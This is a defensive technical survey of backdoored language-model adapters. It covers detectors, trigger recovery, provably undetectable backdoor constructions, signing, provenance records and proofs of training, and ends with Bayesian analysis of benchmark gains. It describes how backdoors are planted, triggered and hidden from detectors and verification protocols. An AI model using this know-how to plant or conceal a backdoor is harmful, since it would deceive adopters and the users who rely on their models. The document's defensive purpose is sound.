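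On Qwen 7B, the two ranges overlapped almost completely, and the AUROC fell to 0.64, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. None of the 19 weight measures that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The random starting point of each training run affected the measure more than the poisoning did, so a new threshold would not have fixed the problem.

On Llama, four other measures perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence, because a useless measure would perfectly separate two groups of three by chance about one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 measures to choose from.

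The thresholds also depend on the adapter's rank, the number of columns in B. A threshold set for rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter at rank 32, clean or not. The configuration file gives the rank, so adopters can correct for this if they have clean adapters of the same rank for comparison.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample. Its detector reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four grids in one layer of the model. Some of these numbers measure how strongly a correction is concentrated in a single direction, on the theory that a rule linking one trigger to one response needs little more than a single direction.

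Researchers trained a separate detector for each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per detector. They then tested each detector on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. The detectors classified all 300 correctly.

But every backdoored adapter used one of two triggers, "cf" or "Important update:", and both appeared in the training and test sets. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the detectors would recognise a backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger. Lelle also tested measures of concentration, which did little better than chance, so the pattern may depend on how the adapter was trained. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector.

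A hub or security company could make 500 labelled adapters for each popular model and use them to screen everything people upload for that model. A developer considering one adapter is unlikely to do that much work.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

When a tool recovers a suspected trigger, anyone can check it by putting it in a prompt and seeing how the model responds. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the results of a multi-year research programme run by a US intelligence agency. Searching for triggers was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger, while weight analysis worked best on small models. They also warn that large language models accept so many inputs that traditional methods become computationally infeasible.

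Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by getting the model to output some of its training data. Language models memorise parts of what they train on, and Microsoft found that backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with formatting marks from its chat template and picks out suspicious strings from the output. It then tests whether each string makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt or give an unusually predictable reply. This can work without the exact trigger because a fragment is often enough to activate the backdoor.

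*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner Microsoft tested detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed reply, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the tests included backdoors added with LoRA. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models whose backdoors produced insecure code, where the output varies. These are the strongest results from 2026 for recovering unknown triggers from large models.

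The scanner may do worse when the trigger is a topic, as in BenchDoor's tweets about AI, because it may have no fixed string to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model with a backdoor of this kind and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned data (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

Their own method starts with a clean reference model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the ones where their internal activity differs most.

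One backdoor made the model quote the villain Voldemort when a prompt expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that set it off differed from ordinary ones by 204 standard deviations. Similar prompts that didn't set it off still differed by 3.7, enough to point a tester towards the trigger's subject.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models on 518 groups of prompts. They scored how well each model's ten highest-ranked groups matched its trigger, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. However, they deliberately included some groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. A tester whose prompts include nothing close to the trigger would probably learn much less. Someone also has to read and interpret the ranked list that the method produces.

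*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that recovers part of a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each token, compared with those in a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

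The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. The backdoors were in two models with well under a billion parameters, fine-tuned in full rather than with adapters. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade their method, but it succeeded only when it weakened the backdoor too.

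### How many flagged adapters are bad

A detector can make few mistakes and still flag mostly honest adapters, because bad ones may be very rare. Suppose a hub screens 10,000 adapters, 10 of which have backdoors. Its detector catches 95% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | about 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
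| Clean | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |

The probability that a flagged adapter really has a backdoor is

9.5 / (9.5 + 199.8) ≈ 4.5%

The flag is informative, because the probability that the adapter was bad was only 0.1% before the scan. But if the hub removed every flagged adapter, it would remove about 20 harmless ones for each bad one.

A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 9 backdoored adapters and 4 clean ones. But an unusual but clean adapter might fail both tests. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A detector could flag one of these even though nobody planted it.

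For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Published tests are too small to show a rate that low. The last column of this table gives the highest false-positive rate at which a detector would have at least a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of that size.

| Detector | Clean models tested | False alarms | Highest rate consistent with the result |
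|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 150 | 0 | 2% |
| Microsoft | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Khilar | 6 | 0 | 39% |

Even the detectors that made no mistakes on 300 adapters could therefore have the hypothetical 2% false-alarm rate. To show that its rate is below 0.1%, a detector would have to check about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, and those adapters would have to be as varied as the ones people upload.

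False alarms matter less to someone choosing a single adapter. The email developer, for example, could reject the adapter and lose only the five-point gain.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, contains two main results about what an attacker could achieve in principle, each with a different assumption about what the defender can see.

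One proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from a defender who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The attacker adds a component to an existing classifier that treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If the signature is valid, the component controls the output. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Someone who examined the network might notice the extra component, but still couldn't find an input that activated it.

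The other result covers a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer that compute

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Before training, the procedure picks the numbers in g and b at random. Training sets only w. The attacker follows this procedure exactly, except that the numbers in g come from a rigged source. They look random, but there is a secret vector k for which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input reverses every cosine, because

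cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

The sum changes sign, so the network gives the opposite answer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular arrangements of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If the assumption holds, no efficient test can distinguish the rigged network from one that hasn't been rigged. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for a simple network with more common units, based on a different assumption.

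Advances in code-breaking could undermine these results, but only if they broke the particular assumptions these results rely on. Cracking one signature scheme would not be enough, because the attacker could use another. An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would expose the rigged cosine network, but a faster algorithm that was still impractical for large cases would not. Khilar cites later proofs for other kinds of network, including one that no cryptographic advance would affect, because it holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power.

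The cosine result depends on rigged numbers that never change after the attacker picks them. It does not extend to language models or adapters, because training usually adjusts their weights many times. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor could survive such training. The theorem also doesn't apply to backdoors made in easier ways, such as those that Lelle and Microsoft detected.

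*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't get the same kind of protection if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if training learns the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training will also fail. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this prediction.

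Kaneko's result is most useful after an attack, when a company has collected some triggered inputs and wants to work out the full rule. It doesn't show how to detect a backdoor without such examples, and someone who has just downloaded an adapter usually has none. It also doesn't apply when an attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

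## Signatures, provenance records and proofs of training

Testing can't prove that a model has no backdoor, so an adopter may also want evidence of how it was made. Publishers can supply some of that evidence in signed attestations, which can support four claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | A hash that matches the publisher's | Who the publisher is |
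| A named party released it | A signature on the hash | How that party made it |
| It came from stated data and code | A signed provenance record | Whether the record is true |
| The stated training took place | A repeat of the training, a proof of training or a statement from secure hardware | Whether the data or code was malicious |

The value of an attestation depends on who signs it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises adopters to decide whether they trust the signer before checking the signature. If the signed claim later proves false, adopters know which signer to stop trusting.

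The signed claim can even be a benchmark score. A signature can tie the score to one exact file, though it doesn't make the score correct. A signed score for Reflection 70B would have committed Matt Shumer to one set of weights from the start, and outsiders could have tested those weights.

### The case for treating models as a supply chain

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) compares making a model with making ordinary software. Training code corresponds to a program's source code, training data to the outside components the program depends on, and the training run to the build process. An attacker can interfere at any of these points, or later, when someone uploads or stores the finished model.

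Security problems have been reported at several stages of building and sharing models. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run. Attackers have compromised components of PyTorch, a popular software library for building models. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could have let attackers upload models under other people's names.

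Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore argue that publishers should start signing models now. They also consider the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are changing too fast and that any solution would cost too much. Their measurements are good evidence against the objection about cost, at least for signing.

The objection about urgency is harder to dismiss. Signing protects users when someone alters a model after its publisher releases it, but most attackers in the known cases on public hubs uploaded their own files, often under a name that resembled a famous one. A signature would expose such a copy only if the real company signed its models and the user checked for its signature.

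### How a publisher signs a model

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for model signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with several kinds of signing key. One option is Sigstore, a free service that programmers already use to sign software. With Sigstore, signing and checking a model takes six steps:

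1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the artifact, including the weights and configuration files.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary signing key to that account, typically for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the temporary key, which the publisher then no longer needs.
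5. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.
6. Before loading the model, the adopter's program checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity. It then computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

The temporary key removes a common weakness. If a publisher keeps the same key for years, a thief who copies it can sign anything in the publisher's name.

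A company can check the log for signatures it did not authorise, which Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents as a protection against rogue employees. The log also helps users confirm that they have received the same version as everyone else. It doesn't stop anyone from signing a bad model, and it provides these benefits only if someone checks it.

Meiklejohn and colleagues measured how long it takes to hash and sign a model's files on a powerful server. The 30 gigabytes of files for Llama 3.1 8B took 1.5 seconds. The largest model they tried, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 32 minutes, nearly all spent hashing 2.3 terabytes of files. Signing added about half a second. For an adapter of a few megabytes, both steps together would take about a second.

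The adopter has to know whose signature to expect. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models, for example, require the user to enter the company email address that should have signed them. If the developer with the email adapter accepted any valid signature, the check would establish only that somebody had signed the file, possibly using an email account created the same morning.

An adapter's signature also doesn't cover the base model's weights, which sit in another repository, so the adopter has to check them separately.

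### Files outside the signature

Some projects sign only a model's weights or its software packages. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines what an attacker could do with the files that such a signature doesn't cover. These include the templates and scripts that prepare the model's input and format its output, and their configuration files.

The researchers built a demonstration in which a script and a settings file together changed the text that reached the user, without changing the model's weights. Splitting the behaviour between the two files made it harder to spot by inspecting either one alone. The changes to the text were harmless, such as an added banner or disclaimer.

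Across the five models in the main test, the altered text got through in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when the signature covered the weights but not the script and settings. That drop is hard to explain, because a signature has no effect on files it doesn't cover. The experiment's main conclusion doesn't depend on these percentages, though, because anyone can change an unsigned file without invalidating the signature on the weights.

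If the original publisher signs every file, the same change invalidates the signature. Arif and colleagues conclude that full signing blocks the attack, but it does so only if the user requires the original publisher's signature. In their scenario, an attacker takes somebody else's model, changes the surrounding files and uploads the package again, and that attacker could also sign the whole package under a new name.

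The practical threat may be smaller than the success rates suggest. The demonstration relied on a secret value on the computer running the model, which someone who only uploads files wouldn't normally control. The malicious accounts that Düzgün found tampered with the chat templates of their own uploads, so a complete and valid signature would have made no difference.

### Records of data and code

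A signature can identify the account that published the email adapter, but it gives no information about the emails used to train it. For that, the developer needs a provenance record. Programmers have a standard for such records, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), and Google (2023) proposed using it for models too.

A SLSA record for the adapter could contain the hash of the finished file, the version of the training script, the hashes of the dataset and base model, and the name of the service that ran the training. At the lowest build level, the record only has to exist. At the next level, a hosted service has to create and sign it. The highest level also requires the service to keep its signing key inaccessible to the people whose jobs it runs.

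The difference between these levels matters when the adopter doesn't know the publisher. A publisher who both trains an adapter and writes its record can list any dataset. If an independent service runs the training and signs the record, the publisher would have to deceive or compromise that service to get a false record.

A bill of materials for AI is an inventory of the datasets, base models and software that went into a model. It is most useful after something goes wrong. It would not reveal that a dataset contains poisoned examples, but if researchers discover them, a company with good inventories can quickly find out which of its models used that dataset.

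Most publishers on Hugging Face don't provide even the basic information needed for an inventory. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models and found that only 7.1% listed any training datasets and 29.6% listed a base model.

Records are also of little use if nobody acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that companies automatically block any model or adapter that lacks the required attestations. The short paper describes how to test this but doesn't report results. An individual's draft posted with the IETF, which develops internet standards, would link signed records from training data to each answer a model gives. The draft has not been adopted as a standard.

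Publishers who want to keep their data secret can instead commit to it. In the method Meiklejohn and colleagues propose, the publisher hashes every training example, repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and releases only that hash. The publisher can later prove that a particular example was or wasn't in the dataset without revealing the others. Committing to 100 million examples took 96 seconds, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second.

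This could help settle a question about a known document, such as a copyrighted book. It would help much less with a backdoor, because the adopter would have to ask about the exact poisoned example. The publisher could also commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods cannot efficiently tie a signed record of training data to the resulting model.

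### Checking a conversion by repeating it

Many people run quantized copies made by someone other than the company that trained the model. The company's signature on the original weights doesn't cover those copies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who adds a backdoor during quantization can sign the resulting file as validly as an honest converter can.

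An outsider could catch this by quantizing the original again and comparing hashes. Programmers check ordinary software in a similar way, by rebuilding it. Volunteers who rebuild the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, get identical files for more than 96% of them. Quantization suits this check because it takes far less computing power than training and gives the same result when repeated with the same program on the same machine.

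However, different machines can give different results. Suppose the program calculates a × b + c. One machine may round after multiplying and again after adding, while another rounds only once at the end. The tiny difference can change which low-precision number the program stores, so the hashes don't match even though nobody has cheated.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files to find out how many of the converted files outsiders could check. None fully recorded the software and hardware settings used for the conversion. GGUF has no field for most of this information, and some files may still be reproducible by trial and error, so the result is less serious than it sounds.

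Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. After they supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an ordinary Intel-type processor. Making the rounding consistent had almost no effect on quality in their test (perplexity of 10.750 compared with 10.744).

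The publisher also has to share a calibration file, which records the weights that matter most. When Liu and Tsai recreated this file from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tensors. Still, these are small things to publish, and they would let anyone check a conversion without trusting the person who made it.

A matching hash would show that the converter had added nothing to the original weights. If those weights already contained a backdoor, the check would still pass, because an honest conversion would reproduce the file exactly.

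### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

Training is much harder to check by repeating it, since it can take months of computing and two honest runs end in different weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the examples used in between. A checker loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next save and compares the result with the weights saved there.

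Because the two results won't match exactly, the checker accepts the stretch if

distance(repeated weights, saved weights) < δ

The tolerance δ must be larger than the normal variation between honest repeats but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs.

Proof-of-learning was originally meant to let someone prove they had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over who owned it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) disproved the assumption behind the protocol's security, that faking a training record would take as much computing as real training. It showed that an attacker could construct a false history in which every step stayed within the protocol's tolerance, using a fraction of the computing that earlier attacks needed.

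To save time, the original method checked only the largest changes in the weights. Fang and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this rule to steer the checker towards chosen parts of the training history. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works. An earlier attack was less convincing because it required the attacker to choose how often the trainer saved the weights, which the checker can set.

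An adopter worried about poisoning wants to know which data the trainer used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a protocol for checking this, called proof-of-training-data. The trainer gives the checker the full training data, the code and the saved weights. The checker can repeat a few stretches of training, as before, or run two other tests that take less computation.

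One test relies on the fact that a model predicts an example unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

Suppose the trainer says the model was trained on a batch of emails between the sixth and seventh checkpoints. Memorisation of those emails should then jump at the seventh checkpoint and slowly fade afterwards. If it doesn't, the trainer probably used other data. Choi and colleagues found this jump and slow fade in GPT-2 and the Pythia family of language models.

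For the other test, the trainer must commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples. This prevents the trainer from inventing a starting point that leads to the finished model.

Together, Choi and colleagues' methods caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning, and the checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for training. But they did not prove that new attacks would fail, and they acknowledged that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the real data in only a few examples.

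That weakness matters for backdoors. In the *Thought-Transfer* experiment, attackers altered only ten of 1,000 worked solutions. A trainer who used the altered dataset could claim to have used the clean one, and the checker would have little chance of noticing the ten changes.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead removes the variation between graphics chips, so that a repeated training run can match the original much more closely. It also criticises the protocol by Choi and colleagues for covering only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and for assuming that models always memorise recent data.

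Repeating the whole training run would be too expensive for a large model but not for many adapters. The adapters in the BenchDoor experiments took about two hours each to train. A hub could repeat runs of that length for popular adapters if publishers released their data, code and settings. That would catch the ten hidden replacements, provided the hub could reproduce the original run exactly.

In theory, a trainer could also prove mathematically that the training was correct without revealing the data. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that such zero-knowledge proofs exist for simple models and some neural networks. Nobody had shown that they could work for large models without taking too long or becoming too big.

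### Training inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the program before running it and signs a statement with a key that the manufacturer built in. For training, the statement could include the hashes of the dataset, the base model and the finished adapter.

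An adopter would check the hardware manufacturer's signature and compare the hashes with the publisher's record. The adopter would not have to repeat the training, and the data could stay private. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest using such hardware to confirm that a publisher's commitment to a dataset is accurate, but they leave developing the idea to future work.

The adopter would have to trust the manufacturer and the hardware. In 2018, researchers extracted the keys that Intel's SGX, one such system, used to sign its statements. With a stolen key, an attacker could sign a statement about training that never happened. The risk is greatest when the publisher owns the machine and has long, unsupervised access to it.

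### A valid signature on a malicious adapter

Suppose an attacker makes the backdoored email adapter and provides every attestation in the table. The attacker opens an email account and signs all the files. A hosted service trains the adapter on secure hardware, then signs an accurate record of the dataset, the code and the result. The dataset contains 100 emails that mention a certain supplier and have the wrong urgency label.

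The adapter still marks the supplier's emails as not urgent, even though every claim in these records is true. The files are unchanged, the account released them, the adapter came from that dataset, and the training took place.

However, this attack leaves evidence, because the poisoned examples are in a dataset with a known hash. If the dataset is public, somebody may find them. The attacker also can't quietly swap the dataset for a clean one after the backdoor comes to light. A company with customers would have a strong reason to avoid leaving such evidence, but an anonymous attacker can abandon the account and open another.

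Attestations are most useful when the adopter already has some reason to trust the signer, or when others can inspect the records. Google (2025) similarly assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy when it argues for signing models.

### Who signs and who checks

Large companies have begun to sign their models. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (October 2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signed its Granite models partly as an experiment to get feedback from users.

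NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. If an employee or intruder altered the model between the end of training and publication, that signature would cover the altered version. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing at the end of training as well.

Ordinary publishers have been much slower to adopt signing. Hugging Face has long let them sign their uploads, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found fewer than 2% of models had such signatures. Few developers also used an older signing system on the main library of Python packages, and users couldn't verify many of the signatures. The library dropped the system in 2023.

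Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies publish signed models, but the people who deploy them still have to set up the checks. A tool in Red Hat's signing product can check a model automatically before it runs, but only in parts of a system that an administrator has labelled for checking.

OpenSSF recommends that model hubs sign each model with the uploader's account during upload, verify the signature and display the result. This would probably increase adoption of signing more than asking thousands of hobbyists to install a program. But it could also weaken the protection, because an attacker who uploads a model with a stolen token might also get a valid signature from the hub.

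### What governments ask for

Governments have mostly asked for better records of training data. In May 2025, American security agencies and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued non-binding guidance advising organisations to track where their data comes from and to use digital signatures to detect changes.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally takes on this duty only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a small adapter would use far less.

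Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply with the Act. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 18 models from companies that had signed the code with 21 from companies that hadn't. The signatories scored 45.1% for openness about training and data, while the others scored 51.2%. This suggests that a buyer shouldn't treat a company's signature on the code as evidence of open training data. It doesn't show that the code made companies more secretive, since the other group probably contained more open-weight models.

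A model's origin can also be what worries a government. A valid signature from Alibaba would confirm that a Qwen model came from China, which is what concerned the House committee chairmen.

### Costs, secrecy and false reassurance

A small publisher can sign its releases with Sigstore for free, without having to look after a long-term key. Evidence of how a model was trained costs much more. A publisher who trains adapters on a home computer would have to rent a hosted service or secure hardware to get an independent record of the training, or store many sets of intermediate weights for a proof of training.

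Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A company may have trained on customers' emails that it has no right to share, and proof-of-training-data requires the checker to see all the training data. A regulator or independent auditor could inspect the data privately. The public would have to trust the auditor, but the audit would still be better evidence than the publisher's word alone.

These systems could also favour large firms. If a company accepts models only from a list of approved signers, the list will probably contain Google and Meta and leave out a careful student with one good adapter. A paper from the Coalition for Secure AI presents this partly as a benefit, arguing that more trusted producers will gain market share. Its editors came from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, and Google and NVIDIA would probably be among those that gain.

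Adopters who judge models only by the publisher's name favour famous publishers, but asking for open records could help unknown ones. This is because a student who publishes the data, code and settings for a small adapter gives outsiders more to check than a large company that signs a model and keeps its training data secret.

Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that attestations could become a box-ticking exercise and create a "false sense of transparency". The survey by Digregorio and colleagues suggests the worry is reasonable, since a flawed "safe mode" made practitioners much more comfortable loading a model. A "signed" badge could have the same effect on the email developer. If hubs signed every upload automatically, the anonymous adapter would carry the same badge as a model from IBM. A more useful label would name the account that signed the adapter, give the account's age, and state that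 the publisher provided no record of the training data.

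## When a benchmark gain should lower trust

The developer with the 500 emails cannot rule out a backdoor in the adapter through testing or signatures. The five-point gain, which the developer has so far treated only as a benefit, is also evidence about the publisher and can justify more or less trust in them.

### Deriving the rule

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let C mean that the adapter is compromised, H that it is honest, and G that it shows the gain. Then

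P(C | G) = P(G | C) × P(C) / P(G)

P(H | G) = P(G | H) × P(H) / P(G)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(G):

P(C | G) / P(H | G) = [P(C) / P(H)] × [P(G | C) / P(G | H)]

The left side is the odds of compromise after the developer sees the gain, and the first bracket is the odds beforehand. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how often compromised adapters show such a gain divided by how often uncompromised ones do. The gain should lower trust if the ratio is above 1, raise it if the ratio is below 1, and leave it unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

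### Which way the ratio points

A high score is reassuring against attackers whose way of adding a backdoor usually damages performance on the useful task, as merging one into an adapter did in the LoRATK experiments. If 2% of compromised adapters and 5% of clean ones reached that score, a compromised adapter would be 0.4 times as likely as a clean one to reach it, and a prior risk of 1 in 1,000 would fall to about 1 in 2,500.

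Other attackers want their adapters to be adopted, so they keep adjusting an adapter until it scores well and discard the versions that don't, while many honest hobbyists publish whatever they have. BenchDoor's gains show that such an attack is feasible, so P(G | C) can be high. But the ratio also depends on how often honest publishers reach the same score, and clean data would probably have raised most of the BenchDoor scores at least as much. The ratio is well above 1 only when few honest publishers reach the score, perhaps because nobody else has worked on the task.

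Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the seals that certification companies sold to websites. The paper derives the same rule from Bayes' theorem: a seal should reassure visitors only if trustworthy sites display it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman then checked the sites against safety tests by the company SiteAdvisor. Among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest, according to Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, so the seal should have made visitors trust a site less.

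TRUSTe (2006) disputed this, noting that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes. Those figures don't show whether bad sites were more likely to apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and harmful downloads, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements had a small positive value in the same study, which suggests that the problem was how easily a bad site could get TRUSTe's seal.

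### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters and 1 in 1,000 is compromised. 90% of the compromised adapters and 5% of the others show a gain of at least five points.

| | Shows the gain | Doesn't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the gain raises the odds that an adapter is compromised from 1/999 to 18/999, a probability of about 1.8%. This matches the count of 90 compromised adapters among the 5,085 that show the gain. For an adapter without the gain, the risk of compromise falls to about 1 in 9,500.

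The gain makes a backdoor almost 18 times as likely, but more than 98% of the adapters that show it have no backdoor. The gain is therefore a reason to trust an adapter less, but not enough to accuse its publisher. Whether the lower trust should change a developer's decision depends on how much the developer could benefit or lose from using the adapter.

### The adoption decision

Suppose the gain is worth $10,000 to the company and a triggered backdoor would cost it $1,000,000. To keep the sum simple, assume that the company gets the $10,000 either way and that every backdoor eventually causes the full loss. The expected value of adopting is

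$10,000 − P(compromised) × $1,000,000

Adoption is worth $9,000 at the prior risk of 0.1%, but loses about $7,700 at a risk of 1.8%. It breaks even at 1%, and a likelihood ratio of about 10 would be enough to raise the risk from the prior to that level.

A developer who sees the gain and still uses the prior makes the mistake of counting the gain as a benefit while ignoring it as evidence.

The $10,000 also has to be compared with the value of the best alternative. If the adapter beats that alternative by only one point, worth perhaps $2,000, adoption pays only if the risk is below 0.2%.

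### A cause that other people can reproduce

Now suppose the publisher explains the gain by linking to 20,000 labelled support emails and a training script on the adapter's page. Two unconnected people use them to train their own adapters and get the same five-point gain. If honest adapters made this way show the gain 85% of the time, the ratio drops from 18 to 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. The risk returns to about 0.1%, and adoption is worth about $8,900.

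The explanation has to account for the size of the gain. If 200 extra examples usually add half a point, a publisher who attributes a five-point gain to 200 examples has left most of it unexplained. Someone also has to test the explanation, because a language model can write a plausible account of a training run in a minute, whether or not the run took place. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives in science, argues that generative AI breaks the connection between looking convincing and being true.

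Reproducing a gain only brings the ratio back towards 1 and doesn't push the risk below the prior, because anyone who trains on a poisoned dataset may reproduce the backdoor along with the gain. For example, outsiders who repeated the *Thought-Transfer* training would have confirmed the improvement and noticed nothing wrong.

### Picking the highest score of many

A developer who tests several adapters and keeps the best one is selecting for whatever high scores go with. Suppose again that each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, and that a compromised one would win the comparison 90% of the time. If the developer picked at random, the risk would be 0.1% regardless of the number of candidates. For the top scorer among N candidates, it is approximately

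0.9 × (1 − 0.999^N)

| Candidates tested | Risk that the winner is compromised |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 8.6% |

With 20 candidates, the result is almost the same as in the worked example. Only one adapter in 20 can come first, so a benign adapter is about as unlikely to win as it was to show the five-point gain. At the same stakes, adoption is no longer worthwhile once the developer tests 12 candidates. The winner's curse slightly weakens the case for adoption, because the real benefit is probably smaller than it looks.

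This depends entirely on the 90%. If compromised adapters scored the same as uncompromised ones, choosing the highest-scoring adapter would be as safe as choosing at random, and if they scored worse, it would be safer.

An attacker also can't rely on a slightly better adapter ranking first, because chance can change the order of close scores. In the random samples that Xu and colleagues drew from SWE-bench Verified, each of the two tied leaders came first only about 30% of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26% of the time.

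A developer can treat all candidates within the margin of error of the top score as tied and choose the one with the best provenance. This gives up little expected performance, and an attacker who wants to win on score alone has to beat every candidate with documented provenance by a clear margin.

### Whether a gain works as a costly signal

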